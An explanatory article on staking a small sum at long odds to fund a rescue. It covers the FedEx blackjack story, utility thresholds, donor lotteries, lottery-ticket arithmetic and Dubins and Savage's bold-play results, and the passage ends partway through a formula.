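# Long-odds bets to fund a rescue: when to stake a small sum on an unlikely win

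## What is a long-odds bet that funds a rescue?

A long-odds bet is one that will probably lose but pays many times the stake if it wins. People sometimes place one because they lack the fixed sum they need to clear a debt, pay for an operation, keep a company open or, in the more speculative writing on the subject, avert a catastrophe. The money they have is too little to fund the rescue, but betting it gives them a small chance of winning enough. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied when such a bet makes sense. Business writers know the idea mostly through a story about Fred Smith, the founder of the delivery company FedEx.

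### Fred Smith in Las Vegas

Smith founded FedEx, then called Federal Express, in 1971 and began flying parcels overnight in April 1973. Fuel prices rose, and by mid-1974 the company was losing more than $1 million a month, according to Entrepreneur's *Fred Smith An Overnight Success*. Its cash fell to about $5,000. Fuel suppliers required payment each Monday for the week ahead, according to Priceonomics, and the next payment was $24,000. Smith asked the board of General Dynamics, a defence contractor, for money but got none, and he flew to Las Vegas instead of home to Memphis.

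The best source for what followed is Roger Frock's memoir, *Changing How the World Does Business* (2006). Frock had joined the company in 1972 as general manager and head of operations. In a passage reprinted in Now I Know's *How FedEx Gambled Its Way to Success*, he returns to Memphis on the Monday, finds nearly $32,000 in the bank and asks Smith where it came from. Smith says he won $27,000 in Las Vegas. When Frock protests that this was their last $5,000, Smith replies, "What difference did it make?" Without money for fuel, the planes could not have flown anyway. The $5,000 stake and the $27,000 add up to $32,000, so the famous $27,000 was the winnings, not the total.

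Frock is a good witness to the bank balance and to Smith's explanation of it, but he did not see the gambling. Only Smith knew the full details, as Priceonomics points out, and no journalist checked them at the time, when Federal Express was a small company in trouble. Frock's memoir came out some thirty years later. But Smith repeated the story to the press, and in a 2017 essay quoted in Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack* he conceded that "No business school graduate would recommend gambling as a financial strategy". The bet very probably happened, in roughly these amounts, though nobody recorded how Smith played or how near he came to losing everything.

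Other details vary between accounts. In Transport Topics' 2025 obituary, *Fred Smith, FedEx Chairman and Founder, Dies at 80*, Smith uses the winnings to pay wages. Financial Times' *'Heart and soul of FedEx' Fred Smith dies*, from the same week, says the money went to the fuel bill, puts the crisis in 1975 and says only that Smith "is said to have" gambled. Smith called the wages version a myth in a 2008 television interview, according to the Ecuadorian newspaper El Universo. *The Art of the Overbet* (Zvi, 2018), a blog essay on when to stake far more than prudent gamblers do, has the founder of UPS betting the company's funds on black. The top comment under the essay corrects this to Smith and FedEx. The bet on black cannot be right either if it was a single spin of the roulette wheel, because a win would only have doubled the stake to $10,000, leaving Smith $14,000 short.

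Frock claimed only that the win kept the company in business for another week, though retellings also tend to credit it with saving the company. Smith told Entrepreneur that the money "wasn't decisive, but it was an omen", and in the 2008 interview he compared it to a drop in a bucket beside what the company owed. The winnings gave the company another week in which outside money could still arrive, and that money completed the rescue. Entrepreneur puts it at $11 million, while Priceonomics describes several more months of borrowing, with employees holding on to their pay cheques uncashed, before $24.5 million of new funding and a $27.5 million loan.

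### Stake, target, baseline and odds

Smith's stake, the sum he put at risk, was $5,000, and his target, the sum the rescue cost, was $24,000. By his account, anything less than the target would have left the planes on the ground, whether he had $5,000 in the bank or $15,000.

The baseline is what happens if the agent does not bet, including the best other use of the stake. Smith assumed that his fleet would be grounded, which may have been too pessimistic. El Universo reports that the memoir also describes managers writing cheques the company could not cover and asking pilots to put fuel on their own credit cards. If Smith could have done either that weekend, some flights might have left on Monday without the winnings.

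The probability of an event is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, or about 0.17. Odds express the same chance as a ratio. Five faces of the die are not a six and one is, so the odds are 5 to 1 against. Bookmakers quote payouts in the same form, and a winning bet at 5 to 1 returns the stake plus five times that amount.

The expected value of a bet is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. A $10 bet on rolling a six at 5 to 1 returns $60 with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is $10. Gamblers call a bet fair when its expected value equals the stake, as it does here. Casinos do not offer fair bets. The house take is the share of the stake that a bettor loses on average to whoever offers the bet. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them black, so a $100 bet on black returns $200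 with probability 18/38. Its expected value is $94.74, and the house take is about 5.3%.

A fair bet that turned $5,000 into $24,000 would win with probability 5/24, or about 21%, because 5/24 of $24,000 is the $5,000 staked. The house edge lowers that chance by an amount that depends partly on how the gambler bets. Smith said he had played a lot of cards in Vietnam and was good at blackjack. Skill can reduce the house edge, so one in five is a reasonable guess at his chance of winning, which is high for a long-odds bet.

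### A thousand dollars and a million-dollar rescue

Longer odds and rounder numbers make the structure easier to see. An agent has $1,000. The rescue costs $1,000,000, and anything less buys no part of it. Nobody will lend the difference. Someone offers a fair bet that wins once in 1,000: the agent hands over the $1,000 and receives $1,000,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing with probability 0.999. The expected value is

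0.001 × $1,000,000 + 0.999 × $0 = $1,000,

which is what the agent had to begin with. In expected money the bet changes nothing. The chance of the rescue, however, goes from 0 to 0.001.

Suppose a thousand agents are in this position, each with a separate rescue to fund. If they all keep their money, no rescue takes place. If they all bet, one rescue takes place on average, and about 999 agents lose $1,000 each. The bets move existing money into fewer hands without creating any more, so that a winner can afford a rescue that costs $1,000,000.

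A house take makes the bet worse. If the operator keeps the prize at $1,000,000 but cuts the chance of winning to 0.0009, the expected value falls to $900 and the house take is 10%. The agent loses $100 on average, but the bet still raises its chance of rescue above zero.

Whether the bet is worth taking depends on how good each outcome is for the agent, which economists measure as utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars they have, $10,000 has a utility of 100 and $40,000 has a utility of 200, so four times the money is only twice as good. A graph of this utility against money is concave. It keeps rising but flattens, because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Expected utility is the same weighted sum as expected value, with utilities in place of dollars.

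An agent with a concave utility curve is risk averse, which means they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. For example, a coin toss that pays $10,000 or nothing has an expected value of $5,000. Its expected utility for the square-root agent is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is the utility of $2,500. The agent would therefore sell the toss for any sum above $2,500, which is half its expected value.

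On the same curve, an agent whose only money is $1,000 gets a utility of about 31.6 by keeping it. Betting it all gives an expected utility of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, the same as having $1. This is a sound argument against the bet for someone who would spend the winnings on ordinary comforts.

### What can make the bet sensible

When a bet would fund a rescue, that argument can fail because of the shape of the payoff, what happens without the bet, or the consequences of losing.

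A threshold payoff is small or nil below the target and jumps when the agent reaches it. Suppose the rescue has a utility of 1 and every outcome short of it has a utility of 0. Keeping the $1,000 then has an expected utility of 0, and betting it has an expected utility of 0.001. This utility curve has a step, unlike the smooth square-root curve, so an agent who is cautious about ordinary spending can consistently take this bet. Zvi finds the same step in tournaments of the card game Magic. Players often choose "safe" decks, although winning half the rounds pays nothing and winning three quarters of them usually pays very little compared with winning the event, so they should welcome a deck with more erratic results. Another example in the essay is the film *Rounders*, whose hero has $10,000, owes the mob $15,000 by the next day, and goes looking for a poker game. His payoff has the same step,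 although this isn't a long-odds bet, since at fair odds he would reach $15,000 two times in three.

Zvi presents these cases as exceptions to Kelly betting, a rule for staking the fraction of one's funds that makes them grow fastest in the long run. A commenter, gjm, correctly answered that maximising expected utility already gives the right answer when the choice is to win or die. Desperate people can use the same theory of rational choice as everyone else, as long as they account accurately for how much each outcome matters to them. For some of them, the value of money jumps at the amount that would pay for the rescue.

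A step does not justify the bet if the agent has a better use for the stake. Suppose that keeping the $1,000 preserved a 0.0004 chance that a lender would supply the rest, and that betting it ended that chance. The bet would then raise the probability of rescue by 0.0006 instead of 0.001. If the lender's chance were 0.002, the bet would lower it. So the case for betting is strongest when rescue is unlikely without the bet. Zvi describes sports gamblers with savings in the middle five figures who risked only 1–3% on each wager, as careful bettors should, and then spent most of a good month's profit on food and rent. Their caution protected a position that was failing anyway. The economist Xinyu Hou defends Smith on similar grounds in El Universo, arguing that without the bet the company would have closed and sold its assets cheaply, and its suppliers and lenders would probably have recovered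 very little.

The bet also has a downside, which is how much worse off the agent is after losing than at the baseline, without the bet. Anyone who places a bet that loses 999 times in 1,000 should think mainly about losing. If the agent's $1,000 was also next month's rent, a loss brings an eviction on top of the missed rescue, and utilities of 0 and 1 no longer describe the choice.

Zvi argues that most of what people have is friends, family, health, reputation and the ability to work, rather than money, so a person who loses all their cash has usually lost only a small part of it. But Zvi says people underestimate the harm of running out of cash, since borrowing in a hurry takes time and goodwill as well as interest. The essay also describes how Zvi returned to sports betting with a limited sum set aside for it and lost it all. Zvi called this "very good" because it settled the matter and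 freed the time for other work.

Smith's shrug implied that losing would have made no difference. The Venezuelan economist Daniel Cadenas, also in El Universo, calls the bet irresponsible and irrational, and asks how Smith could have faced banks and investors afterwards. The objection has some force even on Smith's own terms, because the winnings kept the company going for only a week and its survival depended on those investors. If he had lost and they had heard where the last $5,000 went, the damage could have been much larger than $5,000. But if they would have refused him anyway once the planes stopped, Smith was right that losing would have made little difference. The surviving accounts do not show whether they would have refused him.

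### Two neighbouring ideas

This kind of bet differs from a hedge, which is a bet or contract that someone chooses because it pays out when they most need the money, as fire insurance does after a fire. Smith's blackjack hands would have paid the same whether or not he had a fuel bill to meet.

Some writers discuss the long-odds gamble using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches and every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some of them. If a quantum event decided the $1,000 bet, they would say that the agent wins and can pay for the rescue in branches that together carry a thousandth of the total weight quantum theory assigns.

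## When does the bet beat spending the money directly?

A sum too small for the rescue can usually do some other good. An agent with $1,000 could give it to an unrelated charity. If the agent bets the money instead, the charity will probably get nothing. Whether the bet is worth making depends on how much good a dollar does as part of a large sum compared with a small one.

### The betting condition

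Let V(x) be the good that an agent can do with a sum x by spending it as well as possible, with V(0) = 0. The agent stakes s on a bet that pays the target T or nothing, and the house take is t. The bet returns (1 − t)s on average, so the chance of winning is

(1 − t)s/T.

Multiplying this chance by V(T) gives the expected good of betting. Spending the stake directly does V(s) of good. Dividing both by s shows that the bet is better when

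(1 − t)V(T)/T > V(s)/s.

V(x)/x is the average good per dollar when the agent spends x. The bet beats spending the stake directly only if this average is higher for the payout than for the stake, by enough to cover the house take, t. Any tax on the winnings is part of t. The condition assumes that the agent should maximise expected good, which some philosophers dispute when the chance of success is tiny.

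In the example of the agent with $1,000 and a rescue that costs $1,000,000, suppose the rescue has a value of 1 and the best direct use of the $1,000 has a value of 0.0001. A fair bet wins with probability 0.001, so its expected value is 0.001, ten times that of direct spending. If the house takes 40%, the expected value falls to 0.0006, which is still six times that of direct spending. If the house takes 95%, it falls to 0.00005, half that of direct spending. The break-even take is 90%, because a dollar does ten times as much good in the rescue as it does when spent directly.

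The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.0001. If direct spending did 0.002 of the rescue's good, even a fair bet would lose.

When returns diminish, the graph of V is concave and the average good per dollar falls as the sum grows. V(T)/T is then smaller than V(s)/s, so even a fair bet does less good on average than spending the stake directly. Hoffman's *Claim explainer* (2016), a blog post about lotteries for charity, gives the example of someone with no kitchen knives. That person would rather have one knife for certain than an even chance of two, because the first knife already cuts everything, though it cuts some things badly. Many charities are in a similar position. One with a budget of $50,000 a year would generally prefer a sure $10,000 to a one-in-ten chance of $100,000. Roy (2020) thinks that money generally has diminishing returns and that lotteries for money are useful only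 when it doesn't.

### Why cautious people buy lottery tickets

Economists had the same difficulty explaining ordinary gambling. In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage observed that someone with diminishing marginal utility of money would never take a fair bet (quoted in Starmer 2004, *Friedman's Risky Methodology*). Lottery tickets are usually much worse than fair. Yet many people who buy them also buy insurance, which makes sense only for someone who dislikes risk. Pryor notes in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective* that some lottery players would not normally bet on a coin toss.

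Friedman and Savage kept expected utility theory but changed the shape of the utility curve. Appelbaum and Katz, in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, describe the curve as concave, then convex, then concave again. On the convex stretch, each extra dollar adds more utility than the last. Someone whose wealth lies on the lower concave stretch, near the start of the convex one, insures their house because a fire would move them down the steep part of the curve. They may also buy a lottery ticket, even at poor odds, because buying it reduces their utility very little and a win would move them across the whole convex stretch. They refuse a coin toss for a small sum because either outcome would leave them on the lower concave stretch.

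The curve explains the behaviour because Friedman and Savage chose its shape to do so. They wanted economists to judge the theory by its predictions, and did not suppose that anyone consults "a wiggly utility curve" before buying a ticket. So the curve gives no independent reason to think the ticket is a good buy.

Ng's *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?* (1965) gives one reason to gamble, which is that some purchases are indivisible. Half a house or a third of a university degree is worth much less than its share of the price. *Do consumers gamble to convexify?*, by Crossley, Low and Smith, shows that even risk-averse people may gamble for such a purchase if they cannot borrow enough to make it.

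Suppose someone has $10,000, their utility from ordinary spending is the square root of the dollars they spend, and a van costing $10,000 would add 60 to their utility. Buying the van now would leave nothing to live on and give a utility of 60, compared with 100 for keeping the money. They can instead pay $1,000 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10,000 to buy the van. Win or lose, they keep $9,000 for ordinary spending, which gives a utility of about 94.9. The ticket therefore reduces their utility from ordinary spending by about 5.1, but the chance of getting the van adds an expected 0.1 × 60 = 6. They should buy the ticket, and could accept a house take of up to about 14%.

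Someone who could borrow the money, or had time to save it, would have no reason to gamble. Hoffman describes the susu, a savings club whose members each pay a fixed sum into a pot every week and take turns to receive it. Each member gets back exactly what they paid in, but as a lump sum, so a susu is better than a lottery for someone who can wait. Fred Smith could not wait, because his fuel bill was due on Monday. Field evidence is needed to show how far indivisible purchases explain real ticket sales, but a rescue with a fixed price has the same structure as the van example.

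### Donor lotteries

Charitable donors face thresholds too. The philosopher William MacAskill described a charity that wanted to hire a programme manager, and doubted that paying 1/50 of the cost would do 1/50 of the good. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the donor could take a 1/50 chance of giving 50 times as much. *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors* (Shulman 2014) considers doing this through casinos or derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Fees and taxes would reduce the gift, and Shulman thought investments would keep these lowest.

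Shulman's *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016) proposed a cheaper method. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Donors get a tax deduction when they pay in, and recommend later where the charity should send the money. In a donor lottery, several people pay into such a fund, and a random draw picks one of them to recommend grants for the whole pot. Each entrant's chance is proportional to their contribution. The house take is close to zero because no casino is involved, and the winner owes no tax on the pot because the money has already gone to charity.

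Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, organised the first draw in January 2017, using Christiano's own fund. They planned to offer a 1% chance of directing $99,000 for each $1,000 contributed. The remaining $1,000 of each $100,000 would be Christiano's fee for the risk of having to make up any shortfall in the pot. Christiano's *Donor lottery details* (2017) changed the pot to $45,650, the total the 18 entrants had paid in. This meant that one of them was certain to win, and Christiano bore no risk and charged no fee. The winner could still take a double-or-nothing bet to reach $100,000. Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had contributed $5,050 and had an 11% chance, won.

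Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, later ran the draws at a larger scale. Under the rules in its *Donor Lottery* guide, the organisers fix the size of the pot in advance and a wealthy backer guarantees it. Suppose the pot is $100,000, and Alice gives $20,000, Bob $10,000 and Carol $30,000. Alice's ticket covers the first 20% of a range of numbers, Bob's the next 10%, Carol's the next 30% and the backer's the remaining 40%. The organisers announce the time of the draw beforehand and take the winning number from a public source of random digits run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so nobody can quietly repeat the draw. If the number falls 1.2% of the way along the range, Alice wins.

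If a fourth donor, Dave, then enters with $50,000, the first $40,000 fills the rest of the pot and the other $10,000 opens a second pot of $100,000, which the backer also guarantees. Dave's tickets cover the last 40% of the first range and the first 10% of the second. One number decides both pots, so he cannot win twice and his chance of winning is exactly 50%. Any number of people can enter this way at the same odds, and the backer never has to cover more than one pot. The charities that hold the money have the final say over grants and can ask a winner for another recommendation if the first falls outside their rules.

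### What the winner can do with the pot

One advantage of the bet is that only the winner needs to do research. In Hoffman's example, a donor has $5,000 and needs five hours to find a charity that adds a year of healthy life for every $250. Giving directly adds 20 years. A one-in-ten chance of directing $50,000 also adds 20 years on average, but the donor spends the five hours only after winning, so the expected research time is half an hour. A winner would probably want to research for longer. If the winner spent ten hours and found a charity that was 10% more effective, the expected benefit would rise to 22 years for an expected hour of research.

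In this example, V(T)/T is 1.1 times V(s)/s, so the break-even take is about 9%. A fair draw among donors has no take and easily meets the betting condition, but a casino game with a 10% take would fail it unless the donor also valued the hours saved. Much of the case for donor lotteries over ordinary gambling is that a modest improvement in research cannot make up for a large house take.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. Small donors can already follow the recommendations of GiveWell, a large charity evaluator, without doing any research. Hoffman answers that a donor may be unsure whether to defer to GiveWell, and that winning makes it worth the time to find out. A winner who decides to defer can still send the whole pot to GiveWell's favourite charity, but has gained only peace of mind compared with giving the money there directly.

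A bet can also put larger projects within reach. Hoffman imagines someone who wants to start a promising programme and can do nothing with half the necessary funds. A donor who has a tenth of the money can buy a one-in-ten chance of paying for all of it. Giving that tenth directly to the programme would achieve nothing, so for the bet to be worthwhile, the programme has to do more good per dollar than whatever else the donor could fund.

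Some donors do best with small sums. One commenter under Hoffman's post was already researching charities for a blog, so a lottery would save no time. The commenter also thought readers would find a direct gift more convincing than a lottery ticket, and had found that medium-sized charities will often talk to someone who gives $1,000 to $5,000. A contributor to *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* would rather that people with an unusual idea fund it themselves. For these donors, V(s)/s is already high, and a larger pot might not raise it.

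The good done per dollar rises with the size of the prize only up to a point, so the best prize is the sum at which V(x)/x peaks. In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, Shulman puts the best range between $100,000 and $100 million, because very large donors face diseconomies of scale. A single giant fund can overlook small opportunities, and one controversial grant can damage everything else it supports. Shulman suggests that a donor with $1,000 should first try for $100,000 and only then consider another draw. With fair draws, a 1/100 chance followed by a 1/10 chance gives the same 1/1,000 chance of $1,000,000 as a single bet. The two-stage route also lets the winner of the first draw stop and look for good uses of $100,000.

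### Pots, winners and the end of the regular draws

Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page lists pots that grew from $100,000 in January 2018 to $2 million in both January 2022 and January 2023. In the 2022 round, two donors won the right to allocate $2.5 million between them, according to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*. The backer then stopped providing funds, and the next pot was only $100,000. In the discussion under *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, the organisers said that the backer stopped for reasons unrelated to the lottery itself.

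The last draw, on 29 January 2025, had a pot of $200,000. Twenty-one donors contributed $108,577.65 (Baka, Giving What We Can and colleagues, *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, 2024), so the backer held about 46% of the tickets. An anonymous donor won. That April, Giving What We Can ended the programme so that staff could concentrate on the pledge. Its announcement, *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025), reports 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings. The pots on the list add up to about $7.4 million, and most of the difference presumably comes from draws that the backer won.

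Giving What We Can offered its software to a successor and held early talks with two other effective altruist organisations. In December 2025 Lorenzo Buonanno, who helped organise the last draw, confirmed that Giving What We Can was not running another that winter and suggested that donors could organise their own, as the first entrants had. No public draw appears to have taken place in 2026.

Some winners wrote detailed reports on how they chose their grants, including Adam Gleave, who reported in 2018 on the 2017 lottery. Giving What We Can encouraged such reports and published the winners' recommendations even when the winners stayed anonymous. These reports can provide evidence that a winner worked hard on the decision, but not of what the other entrants would have done with their own money. The main support for the claim that lotteries improve giving is therefore still the argument about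 research and scale.

### Does it matter what the other entrants would fund?

On average, the bet moves no money from one entrant's causes to another's, though donors often worry that a loss will send their money to causes they care little about. Suppose ten people each contribute $10,000 and one of them, drawn at random, directs the whole $100,000. Each has a 90% chance of losing control of their own $10,000, an expected loss of $9,000, and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of other people's money, an expected gain of $9,000.

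Hoffman recommends a strict test in which donors enter only if they would find the same bet attractive from a casino. They should assume that every other entrant wants the money for a sports car. If each entrant counts the other winners' grants as partly their own success, together they credit the group with more good than its money can do. Promising to respect one another's values changes nothing on average if all entrants do it equally. A commenter under Hoffman's post worked through the case of two people who each put in $1 and promise to spend a quarter of the pot on the other's causes. Each person's causes get $1.50 after a win and $0.50 after a loss, which averages to the original $1.

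The worry is more serious if another entrant would fund something harmful. If the harm is proportional to the money, the lottery leaves the expected harm unchanged, because that entrant still directs the same amount on average. But if the harmful project needs a minimum sum to work, the lottery helps that entrant just as it helps a good donor. A donor who knows of such an entrant should stay out unless the good they expect from their own larger gift outweighs the extra harm.

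A little-known charity may also receive nothing in a year when most of its supporters enter a general lottery. Roy suggests holding lotteries among people with similar values, so that the losers' money still goes to something close to what they would have chosen. This protects the cause and still saves donors research time.

### A state lottery with a rolled-over jackpot

Anyone can buy a state lottery ticket without finding other donors, but the odds are usually poor. A ticket for Powerball, which operates in most American states, costs $2 and has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot. When nobody wins, the jackpot rolls over to the next draw. In November 2022 it reached an advertised $1.9 billion, or $929 million if taken as a lump sum. Dividing $929 million by 292 million gives an average payout of $3.18 per $2 ticket, so the bet looks much better than fair.

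Having to share the jackpot with other winners reduces this. If other players bought 220 million tickets, a winner would have 0.75 fellow winners on average and could expect to keep about 70% of the jackpot. Under federal rules that year, people could deduct cash gifts to charity of up to 60% of their income, so a winner who gave everything away would still owe 37% tax on the other 40%, and about 85% of the money would reach charity. After sharing and tax, the jackpot would be worth about $1.90 a ticket. The smaller prizes add about 31 cents, for a total of $2.21 in a state without income tax.

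A $2 ticket could bring charities $2.21 on average, but an ordinary gift can bring them more because it is deductible too. A donor who pays tax at 37% and can deduct the full gift can give $3.17 for the same $2 of take-home pay. The ticket comes out ahead only for someone who would get little or no deduction on an ordinary gift. Even then, it raises only about 20 cents more on average, or $12 an hour if each ticket takes a minute. A jackpot winner would also have several hundred million dollars to give away, well above the range that Shulman thinks best.

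Most jackpots are smaller. With a cash prize of $100 million and no other winner to share it, the same ticket returns about 60 cents on average, a house take of 70%. The agent in the $1,000 example could accept that, since the bet there breaks even at a take of 90%. A donor who hopes to do 10% more good per dollar by researching a larger gift could accept only a much smaller take.

### When many donors share one target

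The argument from thresholds assumes that a small gift achieves nothing by itself. The strongest objection to betting for a charity's sake is that this assumption is doubtful when many people are giving towards the same target. Suppose a project needs $1,000,000, and the total from other donors is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $2,000,000. A gift of $1,000 makes the difference if the others fall short by $1,000 or less, which has a probability of 1,000/2,000,000, or 0.0005. Giving the $1,000 directly is therefore already a long-odds gamble that usually changes nothing but occasionally gets the entire project funded.

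A fair bet does no better than the direct gift. It wins $1,000,000 with probability 0.001, but half the time the other donors would have reached the target anyway, so its chance of making the difference is also 0.0005. If the house takes any cut, the direct gift is better.

In general, the answer depends on the gap, meaning the amount still missing after everyone else has given. A gift of x completes the project if the gap is no larger than x, so V(x) is the probability that there is a gap and that it is at most x. If all gap sizes are equally likely, V is a straight line and a fair bet makes no difference. If small gaps are likelier than large ones, V is concave and a fair bet does worse than giving directly. Betting helps if the gap is probably much larger than the gift.

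For example, suppose the others' total follows a bell curve around $500,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000. They will almost certainly fall far short of the rescue's cost, and a $1,000 gift would have about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of closing the gap. If the donor instead stakes the $1,000 on a fair bet that pays $700,000, the chance of winning is 1 in 700. The winnings would be enough about 98% of the time, so the bet has roughly a 1.4 in 1,000 chance of funding the rescue.

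Separate bets can also be worse than cooperation. A thousand people with $1,000 each can fund a million-dollar project for certain by giving directly. If each of them instead takes an independent fair bet on $1,000,000, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A donor lottery avoids this problem because exactly one entrant wins a pot they have all filled, but people who already agree on the project don't need a draw.

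The objection therefore weakens MacAskill's worry about the programme manager. If the charity expects many other donors and cannot tell how much they will give, a gift of 1/50 of the cost may well have about a 1/50 chance of making the hire possible. The threshold matters even less if the charity can carry money over to the next year, since a gift that falls short this year still counts towards the next attempt. In these cases a donor lottery can still save research time, but there is little added benefit from using it to reach the threshold.

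The threshold argument still applies when the donor has good reason to expect no help from others. In Hoffman's example, the programme's founders had already tried an all-or-nothing pledge drive and attracted too few donors, so someone with a tenth of the cost could expect a direct gift to achieve nothing. But a drive can also fail because other donors have seen a flaw in the programme. Hoffman has to assume that they have not, and a real donor would need to check before betting.

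## How should the stake be placed?

An agent who has decided to bet must still choose how much to stake at a time and at what odds. The standard treatment is *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), by the mathematician Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, the statistician who had worked with Friedman on lottery tickets. Their gambler has some money, needs a fixed larger sum, and keeps betting until they reach it or go broke. Any smaller sum is useless to them, so they care only about the chance of reaching the target and accept a high risk of ruin.

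In the simplest version, the casino offers a single even-money bet and accepts any stake. The gambler wins each bet with probability w, regardless of earlier results. For red at American roulette, w is 18/38, or about 0.474. Bold play means staking everything at each turn, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that if w is 1/2 or less, no other way of betting gives a better chance of reaching the target. Schweinsberg explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (2004) that they proved the same for a casino whose only bet pays at longer or shorter odds, as long as the bet is worse than fair.

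### A $15,000 debt at the roulette table

Suppose the hero of *Rounders*, who has $10,000 and owes $15,000, bets on red at roulette instead of playing poker. Under bold play he stakes $5,000, because winning that much would let him clear the debt. If he loses, he stakes his remaining $5,000. A win then takes him back to $10,000, and a loss leaves him with nothing.

Let P be his chance of success when he holds $10,000. He succeeds at once with probability w. If he loses the first bet, which has probability 1 − w, he must win the next one to get back to $10,000, and his chance from there is P again. So

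P = w + (1 − w)wP,

which rearranges to

P = w/(1 − w(1 − w)).

With w = 18/38, P is about 63.1%. At fair odds it would be 66.7%, so the casino's advantage lowers P by less than four percentage points.

Now suppose he stakes $100 at a time. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, sets out the calculation. Let f(n) be the chance of success with n hundred dollars in hand, so that f(0) = 0 and f(150) = 1. After one bet the gambler has either n + 1 or n − 1 hundreds, so

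f(n) = w f(n + 1) + (1 − w) f(n − 1).

It follows that each extra $100 adds (1 − w)/w times as much to the chance of success as the $100 before it. On red this ratio is 10/9. Adding up the steps gives

f(n) = ((10/9)^n − 1)/((10/9)^150 − 1),

and f(100) is about 0.005. By betting cautiously, he cuts his chance of paying the debt from 63% to about 0.5%.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching $15,000 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
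|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play ($5,000) | 63.1% | 2 | $10,200 |
| $1,000 | 48.4% | 52 | $52,000 |
| $500 | 32.0% | 198 | $99,000 |
| $100 | 0.5% | 1,885 | $189,000 |

The effect is even larger for a more distant target. If Fred Smith had played boldly on red, he would have turned his $5,000 into $24,000 about 18% of the time, compared with 21% at fair odds. With $100 bets, his chance would have been about 1 in 500 million. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, points out that the smallest allowed stake is the worst choice in an unfair game. The casino is in effect playing against the gambler for the same money, and small stakes help whichever side has the advantage, which here is the casino.

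### Every extra bet pays the house again

The last column of the table explains the others, because a roulette wheel's house take of 5.26% applies to all the money a gambler stakes, including winnings they stake again, not just the money they brought. Casinos call the amount a gambler exchanges for chips the "drop" and the amount they bet the "action". The action is usually many times the drop, as Downton notes in *Rational Roulette* (1982).

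Let x be the money the gambler starts with, T the target, t the house take and A the average total staked before play ends. The gambler finishes with either T or nothing, so their average final sum is the chance of success times T. It must also equal x minus the average loss, tA. Therefore

chance of success = (x − tA)/T.

In a fair game t is zero, and the chance is x/T however the gambler bets, as long as they never overshoot the target. In an unfair game, the best strategy is to stake as little money as possible before reaching the target or going broke. With bold play, the player in the *Rounders* example stakes about $10,200 on average and loses $535 of it. If he bets $100 at a time, he stakes about $189,000 on average and loses $9,900, nearly everything he has.

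To prove that bold play is best, it is enough to show that the gambler cannot do better by making one different bet and then returning to bold play. If no single change helps, a series of changes cannot help either. For example, if he has $10,000, stakes $1,000 first and then plays boldly from $11,000 or $9,000, his chance falls from 63.10% to 63.00%. The hard part of the proof is checking every possible fortune and stake.

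Some changes to the stakes don't affect the chance of success. He could stake $2,500 first, trying to reach $15,000 before he falls to $7,500. If he does fall to $7,500, he stakes all of it. This strategy also succeeds 63.1% of the time. Siegrist shows that there are infinitely many such strategies, which apply bold play to smaller intervals on the way to the target. So a gambler doesn't always have to make the largest bet available, but this result doesn't justify $100 bets.

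### One long bet or many short ones

A real casino offers a choice of odds. Consider the agent who has $1,000 and needs $1,000,000. A single bet that pays $1,000,000 with a house take of 5.26% wins with probability

0.9474 × 0.001 = 0.00095.

The agent could instead keep betting everything it has on red. Ten wins in a row turn $1,000 into $1,024,000, with probability (18/38)^10, or about 0.00057. Under strict bold play, the agent would stake only the $488,000 it still needs on the tenth bet, not its full $512,000, but this raises the chance only to 0.00058.

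A single bet has the advantage that the house takes its cut only once. A run of ten doublings at roulette keeps 0.9474^10, or about 58%, of its fair value, so the house in effect takes 42%. A single long bet is therefore better only if its own house take is below about 42%. A lottery that kept 70% would give the agent a chance of about 0.0003, so an agent with access to both should choose roulette, even though it would have to win ten times in a row.

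Some gamblers spread their chips over several bets on the same spin. Downton describes players who back black 6 and add an "insurance" bet on red, or who cover 26 numbers with one bet on black and another on a column. These combinations do not change the house take. In 1967 the mathematician G. J. Smith proved a stronger result, now known as Smith's roulette theorem, that betting on several holes of the wheel at once does not increase the chance of reaching a fixed target. The gambler therefore needs to consider only one bet per spin.

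The theorem assumes that the available bets do not overlap, as with the number 1 and black in roulette (1 is red). *The Re-Opening of Dubins and Savage Casino in the Era of Diversification* (Meilijson, 2013) gives a counterexample in which one bet lies inside another, as 1 lies inside red, and a gambler with a fixed target may have good reason to put chips on both. An ordinary roulette table offers overlapping bets, so the theorem can guide real play but may not always hold.

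Smith's theorem does not say which odds to choose. The statistician Yehuda Vardi asked about a casino that offers every possible odds at the same house take. Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp (2009), in *How to Gamble If You Must*, yet another work with that title, report the answer. If the gambler holds a fraction f of the target and the take is t, their chance of success can come as close as they like to

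1 − (1 − f)^(1 − t),

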